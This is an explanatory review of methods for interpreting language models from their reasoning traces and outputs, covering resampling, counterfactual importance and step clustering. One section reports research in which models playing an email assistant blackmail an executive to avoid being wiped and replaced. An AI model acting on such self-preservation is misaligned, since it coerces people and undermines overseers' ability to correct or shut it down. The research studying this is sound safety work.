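# Interpreting language models from their reasoning traces and aggregate behaviour, without access to their parameters

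## What can be observed when the parameters are out of reach

Black-box interpretation is the attempt to explain a large language model from its inputs and outputs alone. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that continue text. What a model writes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone who has the parameters can run the model, read the intermediate values it computes for each word (its activations), and change the parameters or activations to see how the output changes. Methods that do this are called white-box methods.

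Many leading developers publish neither weights nor training data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can then study only behaviour, and compares their position to that of psychology before neuroscience had modern tools for looking inside the brain. Researchers with full access may also want behavioural methods. Stable preferences, for instance, are patterns in what a model does across thousands of occasions, so no single activation can show whether a model has them.

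### One prompt, many texts

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a prompt q, the probability of a whole continuation x₁, …, xₙ is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) · P(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model defines a probability distribution over texts, and generating a reply means drawing one text from it. The software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. One unlikely word early on can change the rest of the text. Asking the same question a hundred times typically produces a hundred differently worded texts, some of which may reach different conclusions. Two common settings that affect the draw are temperature and top-p. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, while a high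 one spreads it more evenly. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability.

Most current models write at some length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model may produce one because the prompt asks for it, but developers now routinely train "reasoning models" to do so. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training usually rewards the final answer and shapes the trace only indirectly, through what the trace contributes to a good answer.

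Writing a trace can change a model's answers a great deal. Ku and colleagues report that models choosing among gambles almost always picked the option with the highest expected value if they reasoned step by step. Without a trace, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. But on some tasks, such as recognising faces or learning a classification that has exceptions, models did worse with a trace, much as people do when they have to reason in words.

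If r stands for a trace and a for an answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the traces that might have come first:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

Someone who collects only a model's answers can estimate how often it gives each one. These frequencies don't show which lines of reasoning the model tends to take or where each one leads, because very different mixtures of traces can produce the same answer frequencies.

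A rollout is one complete sampled continuation from a given starting point to the final answer. The starting point can be the bare question or a point partway through a trace, in which case the fixed part is called the prefix. Resampling means generating many rollouts from the same prefix to estimate the distribution of what follows. Suppose a researcher keeps the first twelve sentences of a trace, generates 100 rollouts from there, and finds that 80 end in answer A. The estimated probability of answer A is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04. Halving that error takes four times as many rollouts, which accounts for much of the expense of black-box work.

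Researchers also pool outputs across many different prompts. A behavioural aggregate is any statistic or structure computed from many outputs, such as a matrix of the model's similarity ratings for pairs of concepts, a utility scale fitted to its choices, or a graph of the steps in its reasoning.

### Measuring how far two distributions differ

Many experiments come down to comparing the answers under one condition with the answers under another, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take an outcome drawn from the first distribution, ask how much likelier it was under the first than under the second, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over outcomes. As a formula, for distributions P and Q,

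D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the answers split 80 to 20 between A and B when the trace contains a certain sentence, and 50 to 50 when that sentence is replaced with a different one. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Studies that score each sentence of a trace by its effect on the answer use comparisons like this.

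The measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.22 instead of 0.19. It becomes infinite if an outcome possible under P has probability zero under Q. This often happens with samples, since a rare answer may turn up in one batch of rollouts and not in the other, and the common remedy is to add a small amount to every count. Two batches from the same distribution also rarely match exactly, so the estimate tends to be above zero even when nothing has changed. The measure also ignores how different the answers are from each other, so a shift from 29 to 30 counts as much as a shift from 29 to 3,000.

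### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the provider's programming interface returns.

A researcher who sees only final answers can still build most behavioural aggregates, because these require just a large set of questions and a record of the replies. Several providers also report the length of the hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation from the time of GPT-5.5, gives this length as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and the interface reports the exact count for each reply. The count is a rough index of how much work a question took, and is perhaps the closest equivalent in language models to the reaction times that psychologists measure.

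For the best-known closed models, outsiders can read at most a summary of the reasoning trace. OpenAI states that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary on request. Google's interface also returns only summaries of what its Gemini models write while thinking. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* reports that the company provides summaries for Grok 4.7 and encrypts the reasoning itself. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the most explicit of these pages, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model, a different model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 omit even the summary unless the developer requests it.

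AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. Providers explain only briefly why they withhold full traces. OpenAI cites safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse. Withholding traces might also help keep them informative. Korbak and colleagues consider whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems, but worry that this would put developers under pressure to train traces to look safe, which may make them a worse guide to what the model is doing. They make no recommendation.

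For interpreting a model, a summary is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. It shows roughly which approach the model took, but the answer followed from the raw trace, which the reader never sees. A second model writes the summary and chooses what to include, so a consideration missing from the summary may have been missing from the trace, or the summariser may have dropped it. Any statistic computed over summaries therefore reflects the behaviour of both models.

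DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows the interface of DeepSeek V4 Pro returning the reasoning text in a separate field from the answer. With full traces, a researcher can split the reasoning into steps, compare hundreds of attempts at one problem, or check whether a trace mentions a hint that the researcher planted in the question. All of this is still observation, so a sentence that regularly comes before a wrong answer may have caused it or may be a symptom of an error already made.

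Telling these apart requires an experiment in which a researcher cuts the trace at a chosen point, deletes or replaces a sentence, and has the model continue from there. The major closed models mostly don't allow this. Anthropic's interface rejects requests that supply the start of the model's reply on Claude 4.6 and later, and on earlier models whenever thinking is switched on. The restriction is not universal, since New API, a third-party service, lists continuation from a prefix as a beta feature of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

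The last level of access is token probabilities, which let a researcher read directly what sampling can only estimate. This matters most for rare events. A token with probability one in ten thousand appears on average once in ten thousand draws, but a single call can return its probability if the interface reports it. According to the documentation of Pydantic, which makes a software library for calling models, the Grok models can return the log probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. Even with complete token probabilities, researchers would still need sampling, because P(a | q) sums over all possible traces, and there are far too many of them to list.

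One level of access does not always include the levels below it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities or set temperature and top-p only when reasoning is turned off. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, has no setting that turns reasoning off, so developers cannot get token probabilities from it. Anthropic also does not allow changes to temperature on its recent models, and their default top-p of 0.99 excludes the least likely tokens from every draw. Samples let an outsider estimate the distribution of the product as the company serves it, which is close but not identical to the model's own distribution.

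Many "black-box" studies of traces use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the method needs full traces and continuation from a prefix. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, give the user the raw trace, but OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that the models it hosts will not offer this for the time being. Such studies still count as black-box because they work only with text and probabilities. But we can only assume that their findings carry over to the closed models that most people use. Those models are trained differently in ways that outsiders cannot inspect, and their interfaces don't allow the experiment that would test the assumption.

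### What kind of explanation behaviour supplies

Even with every level of access short of the parameters, a researcher would have evidence for only some kinds of explanation. Ku and colleagues use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to locate this limit. Marr held in 1982 that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure by which the system approximates that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's own example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. It may add in decimal or binary, using gears or circuits, and the customer sees the same total.

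Behaviour is strongest as evidence at the computational level. Language models learn by predicting the next token in existing text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency has no bearing on correctness. Ku and colleagues describe a test of this prediction on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the correct count was 30, and 17% of the time if it was 29, a number that people presumably write less often. When it had to decode a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models may well count better, but this pattern followed from the training task and could be found without access to the model's parameters.

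At the algorithmic level the evidence is indirect, because the researcher has to infer a procedure from its mistakes. Ku and colleagues give an example from models that take images as well as text. A system that represents objects by reusable features, such as colour and shape, and processes many objects at once should confuse objects that share features. Shown a red square and a blue circle, it might report a red circle. The models did make such errors, and the amount of feature overlap in a scene predicted how often. They also easily found a target with a unique feature, but got worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of distractors rose. People show the same pattern. This is decent evidence that the models represent objects by shared features and process them in parallel, though some other procedure might produce the same errors.

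Studying the implementation level requires access to the parameters. To learn which artificial neurons store a fact, or which components carry out a step, researchers use techniques such as activation patching, where they replace the activations at one place in the network and see whether the output changes. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that not all cognitive scientists accept Marr's scheme, and that in neural networks the procedure and its physical realisation tend to be hard to separate. The scheme is still useful as a rough guide. Researchers can work out from behaviour what a model computes and, in part, which procedure it uses, but they have to study the model's internals to learn the rest.

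The trace may offer a partial way around this, since it looks like the procedure written out in plain language. The architecture of nearly all leading models gives a reason to take it seriously. They are transformers, networks in which information passes through a stack of layers in one direction for each token. Korbak and colleagues observe that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model has written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. But some of the reasoning that matters may stay in the activations, and tests of whether traces report what produced the answer have given reason for caution, so it remains an open question how much a trace shows about the computation behind an answer.

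Pooled behaviour can reveal patterns that a model's direct answers do not. Ku and colleagues describe asking GPT-4 outright whether women are poor at management. It replied cautiously and advised against stereotyping. They then gave it words such as "home", "office", "salary" and "wedding" and had it assign each to "Julia" or "Ben". It often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. One such pairing would mean little, but many together form a pattern. The question is how far such patterns show what a model knows and what it is disposed to do.

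## Measuring which sentences of a trace change the answer

A reasoning trace often has more than a hundred sentences, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of them changed the answer. A sentence can look decisive even though the model would have reached the same answer without it. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the trace itself, and they have done nearly all of these experiments with open-weight models.

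### Forcing an early answer

In the simplest experiment, the researcher cuts the trace after a given sentence, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to force an answer, and records the result. Repeating this many times after every sentence shows how the distribution of answers changes as the trace grows. A sentence gets a high score if the distributions just before and after it differ a lot.

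*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to tenths of a trace instead of sentences. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions from 14 subject areas). Each model wrote a full trace. The researchers cut it after every tenth of its tokens and fed each partial trace back with an ending that closes the reasoning. They then read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token, so they didn't need to sample.

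Accuracy rose as the models received more of the trace. On GPQA Diamond it went from 31–42% with no trace, depending on the model, to 49–73% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro it went from 40–50% to 61–79%. Most models gained fastest in the last 40% of the trace. Their confidence also rose, but by about the same amount for wrong answers as for right ones.

To test whether extra text helps a model regardless of its content, Ballon and colleagues ran controls of the same length as the trace. Accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the no-trace level when random tokens replaced the trace. It usually fell when the trace came from a different question, in one case by 18 points. The real trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points in its original order, but by only 0 to 11 points with its tokens shuffled. Most of the benefit therefore comes from coherent reasoning about the question.

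Forced answering measures what a model can answer immediately, which may differ from the answer it would eventually have reached. In another experiment from the same study, Ballon and colleagues took partial traces from which one model had answered wrongly and gave them to a second model. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b got 18% of these questions right when it had to answer immediately from a partial trace by the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and 61% when it could continue reasoning first. Across all pairs of models and both question sets, continued reasoning raised accuracy by 16 to 43 percentage points on average. Some of that gain does not come from the partial trace, since a strong model can abandon it and start again, but the forced answer was still clearly a poor guide to the final one.

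Forced answering underrates early plans the most. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that a correct answer may depend on a sentence that the model nearly always writes, but only late in the trace. Until then every forced answer is wrong, so the method cannot distinguish an earlier sentence that steered the reasoning correctly from one that did nothing. When they scored sentences by forced answering, calculations scored highest. Stating a plan does not yet enable the model to answer, so the method credits the arithmetic that carries the plan out.

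The method can also pick up quirks of formatting. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped between the 90% and 100% points of the trace because 27% of its traces contained a LaTeX command for drawing a box around the answer. In those cases, the letter probabilities were heavily skewed towards A, whatever the question.

### Rolling out with and without a sentence

To give plans their due, Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning. Their measure, counterfactual importance, compares the answers that the model reaches with a sentence in place and those it reaches when a sentence of different meaning takes its place. For sentence Sᵢ of a trace, the procedure is as follows:

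1. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ, and generate 100 rollouts.
2. Keep the trace only up to the sentence before, and generate 100 rollouts. The model now writes its own replacement, Tᵢ, and continues from there.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 2 in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers in the rollouts that remain and the answers from step 1.

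In symbols,

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(answer | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept) )

All the rollouts share the same text before sentence Sᵢ. If their answers differ by more than sampling noise, the difference must come from what the model wrote at that position and what followed from it.

In step 3, Bogdan and colleagues test automatically whether a replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. They use an embedding model, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare two lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8.

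One problem in the study asks how many bits, or binary digits, the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. The right answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20 bits for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't counted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has just settled on 20 and then writes a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal as a check. With that sentence, 80% of rollouts answer 19 and 20% answer 20. With replacements of different meaning, 30% answer 19 and 70% answer 20. The importance of the sentence is

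0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose that, alongside 60 rollouts with a different replacement, another 40 had proposed the same conversion in other words, and 80% of those 40 answered 19. Without the filter, the batch of 100 would split evenly between 19 and 20, and the divergence would fall to 0.22. The score has no sign, so a sentence that shifted the answers equally far from 19 to 20 would also get 0.58.

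The real trace followed a similar course. The share of rollouts that ended correctly declined steadily between sentences 6 and 12, and by sentence 11 the model had settled on the wrong answer of 20 bits. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there, and the share jumped. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 bits. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering at that point gave zero accuracy, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

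Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements that the model wrote at this position. The two that led to the right answer both proposed converting the number. The other three led to the wrong answer, even though one of them began by noting that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, the fact that explains why 20 is wrong. Each result comes from a single rollout, so luck plays a part, but the example shows how hard it is to judge from a sentence's content what the model will do next.

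### Which kinds of sentence matter

Bogdan and colleagues ran the procedure on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and these 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They left out the part of each trace where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, because no sentence there could have much effect on the answer.

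Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, and a fifth recalled facts or formulas. Plans made up 16%, and expressions of doubt, including backtracking sentences that begin with "Wait", made up 14%. Plans and expressions of doubt consistently had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. Repeating the experiment on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern.

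Calculations score low partly because they have few alternatives. When the model had to replace one, it usually wrote something similar, whereas it more often replaced plans and doubts with something different. A low score for a calculation therefore means that the model would probably have reached the result anyway, but the answer may still depend on that result. Position may also affect the score. Sentences that set up the problem come early and score fairly high, while checks and final answers come late and score low, perhaps because an early sentence has more of the trace left to influence.

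The sample is small, and it consists of problems that this model solved only some of the time. The problems had to be chosen this way because if the model always gives the same answer, there is no change to measure. The ranking therefore describes how one kind of model behaves when it is unsure about a maths problem.

Bogdan and colleagues also use the same rollouts to measure how one sentence affects a later one. They compare how often a close match to the later sentence appears when the earlier sentence is kept and when it is replaced. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The remark that a result seemed "quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later recheck by 0.32.

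### Comparison with attention

Bogdan and colleagues compared these links with two white-box measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. Attention is divided among many parallel units called heads, each of which gives its own weights to the earlier tokens. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, and the first measure scores a sentence by how much attention it receives through these heads from later sentences. The second measure blocks all attention to a sentence and records how much the model's token predictions change in each later sentence.

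Attention scores and the blocking experiment both agree weakly with resampling. A sentence's attention score had a mean rank correlation of 0.22 with its average effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. The blocking experiment had a mean correlation of 0.20 with the resampling links, and the correlation was positive in 19 traces. The mean rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

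Bogdan and colleagues regard correlations of this size as substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different things. Blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes all indirect effects. In slides for a talk called *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) report that black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences. That seems to overstate the agreement, because a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The two rankings would often differ on which sentence in a trace matters most. The correlations also concern effects on later sentences, so they do not show whether attention predicts effects on the final answer.

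The two measures agree better at the level of sentence types. Plans and expressions of doubt receive a lot of attention and have high counterfactual importance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention score to a smaller model of the same family, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and likewise found that many of the influential sentences were planning or self-reflective. Sentences that check earlier work are an exception, because they receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance.

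### Ideas that come back after removal

If we replace a sentence, the model may still write the same content later in the trace, and the rollout is then weak evidence about what would have happened without the idea. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Its experiments edited single steps in four ways, including deletion, and the outcomes were highly correlated across all four. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because a model that loses an important step can still recover the answer from the others.

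*Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), measures how persistently a sentence's idea returns when the trace is resampled. The researcher resamples from the position of the target sentence and searches the new text for its closest match. If the match is close enough, the researcher resamples again from the position of that match, repeating the process until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds the idea survives is the sentence's resilience.

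The same search makes a stricter importance measure possible, which the paper calls counterfactual++ importance. It uses only those rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original:

importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D( p(answer | no sentence from position i onwards resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept) )

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used this measure to test whether the reason stated in a model's trace is the reason it acts. In their scenario, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex and replace it with another system. Models in this position sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their traces may contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which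 a reader would naturally take as the motive.

The experiment covered four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama-based model from Nvidia and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers generated 20 traces that ended in blackmail and made 100 rollouts per sentence. A separate language model sorted the responses into six kinds, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

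Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all rollouts ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of a single batch of 100. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that stated a plan mattered more. These differences appeared only with the stricter counterfactual++ measure. Under the ordinary measure, every type of sentence had roughly the same importance.

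The stricter measure is also biased, because whether an idea comes back depends on how the rollout unfolds. A model that ends up threatening Kyle will usually have written down a plan to do so. Discarding every rollout that contains such a plan leaves mostly rollouts without blackmail, so planning sentences would score highly even if the sentence being tested did little. The same bias probably raises the scores of self-preservation sentences, though less, and the labelling rules would tend to raise them too, because they counted any plan that stressed survival as self-preservation. Those scores still came out near zero, so the null result on self-preservation is more convincing than the positive result on planning.

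However, this result only concerns sentences in the trace. The prompt tells Alex to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and removing a sentence from the trace leaves that instruction in place. A drive towards self-preservation could also act through the activations without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role in current models, but they argue that a decision this complex probably needs explicit reasoning, in which case a motive that mattered should leave some effect in the trace.

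### Sentences the model would not have written

In many earlier studies, researchers edited traces by hand, inserting a sentence such as "But is this the right approach?" to see whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written that sentence at that point. An on-policy edit uses a sentence the model wrote itself. The researcher samples many continuations from the same point and keeps those that express the desired meaning.

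They compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and in a related one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences did things like express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from traces by another model or by the same model in a different context. Their effects on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing clustered near zero. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

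Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately around each inserted sentence, and repeated this analysis on MATH problems. The figures below show how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan afterwards. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence and continued as before.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
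|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But the two kinds changed the plan almost equally often at first, so most of the difference in outcomes must arise later. Macar and colleagues suggest in their slides that text that does not fit triggers the model's error correction, and the model then ignores or overwrites it. In one example, the model had just noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. A handwritten sentence then expressed uncertainty, but the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard without addressing it. In another, the model was considering whether Kyle's girlfriend could interfere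 with the wipe. A sentence resampled from the model dismissed the idea as speculative, and the model then planned to write to the board instead.

The same words after the same prefix give the same distribution of continuations whether a person typed them or the model sampled them, so the larger effect of on-policy sentences must come from their wording. A sentence that the model produces in context tends to address the thought before it, while a stock expression of doubt could be inserted anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent use token probabilities to choose insertions. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making an insertion more likely is apparently not enough to match their effect.

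In maths, however, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than remarks about strategy do. A small effect from a handwritten edit is thus weak evidence that an idea is unimportant, particularly in open-ended decisions, but there is no fixed rule for how much such edits understate its importance.

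### The cost of resampling

The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence makes 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is about as long as the part of the original trace it replaces, the rollouts average half the length of the trace, or about 2,100 tokens. That comes to some 30 million tokens for one trace, about 7,200 times its own length, and around 600 million for all 20 traces. Each batch serves two purposes, because the rollouts that keep sentence 12 are also the ones in which the model writes its own sentence 13. Without this reuse, the totals would double.

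Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, and they consider it better suited to analysing traces afterwards than to monitoring a model in real time. They suggest concentrating the rollouts on a few promising positions. Another way to reduce computation is to make very few rollouts per trace and group similar sentences across many traces, as they did in a study of how a model screens résumés.

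AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), generates no text. It removes one sentence at a time from the question or the trace, runs the model once over what is left, and records how the probability of each later sentence changes. It then fits a linear model to these changes to score every pair of sentences. For a trace of 144 sentences, the language model reads roughly 600,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the number resampling has to generate, and reading a token takes less compute than generating one. On a test of how well the scores match the model's behaviour, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K, AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking measure from *Thought Anchors* by up to 15–30%, depending on the model.

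AttriCoT estimates how much each sentence contributed to the exact words that followed. Unlike resampling, it cannot show which other answers the model might have reached. Deleting a sentence also leaves a trace that the model might never have produced, so the objection to off-policy edits applies here too. Wei and colleagues see the method as a way to explain one trace, and leave the study of distributions over traces to resampling.

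### Thresholds and indirect effects

Every resampling score depends on an automatic judgement of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 0.8 cutoff in *Thought Anchors* is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. *Thought Branches* also uses the median as its cutoff, but with a different embedding model and different traces, so the two studies' standards for "different" are not quite the same.

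In the hexadecimal problem, one of the replacements for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which a human reader would recognise as the same plan as the original. If its wording differs enough to pass the filter, rollouts that follow the original plan are counted among those meant to lack it, and the measured importance is too low. The filter may also wrongly reject a replacement that differs in meaning, because an embedding model may produce nearly identical embeddings for two calculations that differ only in one digit. Resilience and the stricter importance measure depend even more on the cutoff, since they also apply the test to every later sentence.

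A low cutoff can leave too few replacements that count as different. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. In the invented example, 80% of rollouts with the sentence answer 19. If only eight replacements pass the filter, the importance is 0.70 when two of those eight rollouts answer 19, but 0.43 when three do. A ranking of sentences is more trustworthy if it stays much the same across several cutoffs and embedding models.

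A sentence's score measures its total effect on the answer, including any effect through the text that follows it. Even a precise, high score therefore does not show whether the sentence influenced the answer directly or only led the model to write something else that did. It also does not show which feature of the sentence mattered. A sentence that begins with "Wait" might help because it raises doubt, or just because it makes the model reason for longer.

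Low scores are also ambiguous. Suppose a trace contains both a conversion to decimal and a later check for leading zeros, and either is enough to correct 20 to 19. If one is replaced, the other can still correct the answer, so both may score near zero even though the correct answer depends on having at least one of them. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle such cases. Resampling also scores only sentences that are in the trace. A hint in the question can change the answer without being mentioned in the trace, and Macar and colleagues had to study this effect by inserting parts of traces produced with the hint into prompts without it.

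## Finding patterns across many traces

Resampling can show how much a sentence matters within one trace, but the model may choose another method or make another mistake the next time it attempts the same question. The text of one trace doesn't show whether that trace is typical. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a model asked to pick a random number between 1 and 100. The model may lean towards low numbers and still pick 86 in a single trace.

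Researchers therefore collect hundreds of traces on the same prompt. That is too many to read closely, but the traces contain much the same content in slightly different words, so they can be compressed.

### Merging equivalent steps

Semantic step clustering turns a collection of traces on one prompt into a graph. Its developers generated 1,000 traces per prompt, mostly with gpt-oss-20b, and processed them as follows:

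1. Split each trace into chunks, which are short passages that each do one thing, such as state a fact or check a condition. A whole sentence may combine several ideas.
2. Compute an embedding of every chunk and keep merging the most similar groups, as long as every pair of chunks within a merged group has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
3. Find pairs of clusters that remain separate although their average similarity is above 0.75. Show a language model, GPT-4o mini, examples from both and ask whether they should be merged.
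4. Use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to merge sets of clusters in which at least half of all possible pairs got a yes.

Each cluster becomes a node of the graph, and an arrow runs from one node to another if some trace goes directly from a step in the first to a step in the second. The steps "Each hex digit is four bits" and "one base-16 digit takes 4 bits" would share a node. A trace is then a walk from the start of the graph to an answer.

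The merging rules are strict because an earlier version merged any two chunks that were similar enough, so a chain of small steps could connect unrelated chunks. For example, "The number has five digits" might join "five digits give 20 bits", then "so the answer is 20 bits", and then "so the answer is 19 bits". The developers call this semantic drift. They fixed it by requiring a chunk to resemble every member of its cluster and accepting GPT-4o mini's merges only where most pairs in a group matched. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) also merges equivalent steps from different traces, but its rule is more lenient, requiring an average similarity of at least 0.55 between two clusters. Its graph links each step to the premises that support it, whereas the arrows in semantic step clustering only record which step came next.

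The average trace had 316 tokens and became a walk of 33 nodes. Each graph took up about 29 kilobytes, roughly a thirty-fifth the size of the original text. When the developers drew the graphs, they looked dense and had no obvious structure. Most clusters looked sensible, but that doesn't show that the graphs capture anything important about the model's reasoning.

### Predicting where a trace will end

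A graph that captures real regularities should help predict how an unfinished trace will turn out. To test this, the developers made about 100 prefixes for each prompt by cutting randomly chosen traces at a random chunk. They then generated 150 rollouts from each prefix. The quantity to predict was the share of those rollouts that gave the correct answer.

The prediction rests on finding earlier traces that resemble the prefix. The procedure converts the prefix into a sequence of L nodes and slides a window of the same length along each of the 1,000 traces. In each window it finds the longest sequence of nodes that also occurs in the prefix in the same order, allowing gaps. Every matched node v adds 1 − H(v) to the window's score, where H(v) is the entropy of the answers reached by traces through that node. Entropy is zero if those traces all end in the same answer and higher if their answers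 are mixed, so a step that nearly every trace contains, such as restating the question, counts for little. A trace's score S(r) is that of its best window. The predicted share of correct answers is a weighted average over the 20 traces with the highest scores,

predicted share = Σᵣ S(r) · c(r) / Σᵣ S(r)

where c(r) is 1 if trace r ended correctly and 0 if it did not.

The developers tuned the procedure on a competition problem and tested it on six handwritten puzzles. One asks how many holes there are in the two pieces of a bagel after a vertical cut. They compared the graph with five other methods:

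- Gemini 3 Pro, given only the puzzle and the prefix
- Gemini 3 Pro, given 20 example traces as well
- embedding similarity between the whole prefix and whole traces
- the same window procedure with sentence embeddings in place of nodes
- the same window procedure with chunk embeddings in place of nodes

The graph had the lowest average error. Gemini with 20 example traces did about as well, and the other four methods did considerably worse. But guessing 50% for every prefix also beat those four. That guess can never be off by more than 50 percentage points, while a confident prediction can be off by almost 100, so the four weaker methods are easy to beat. The developers acknowledge that no method did very well.

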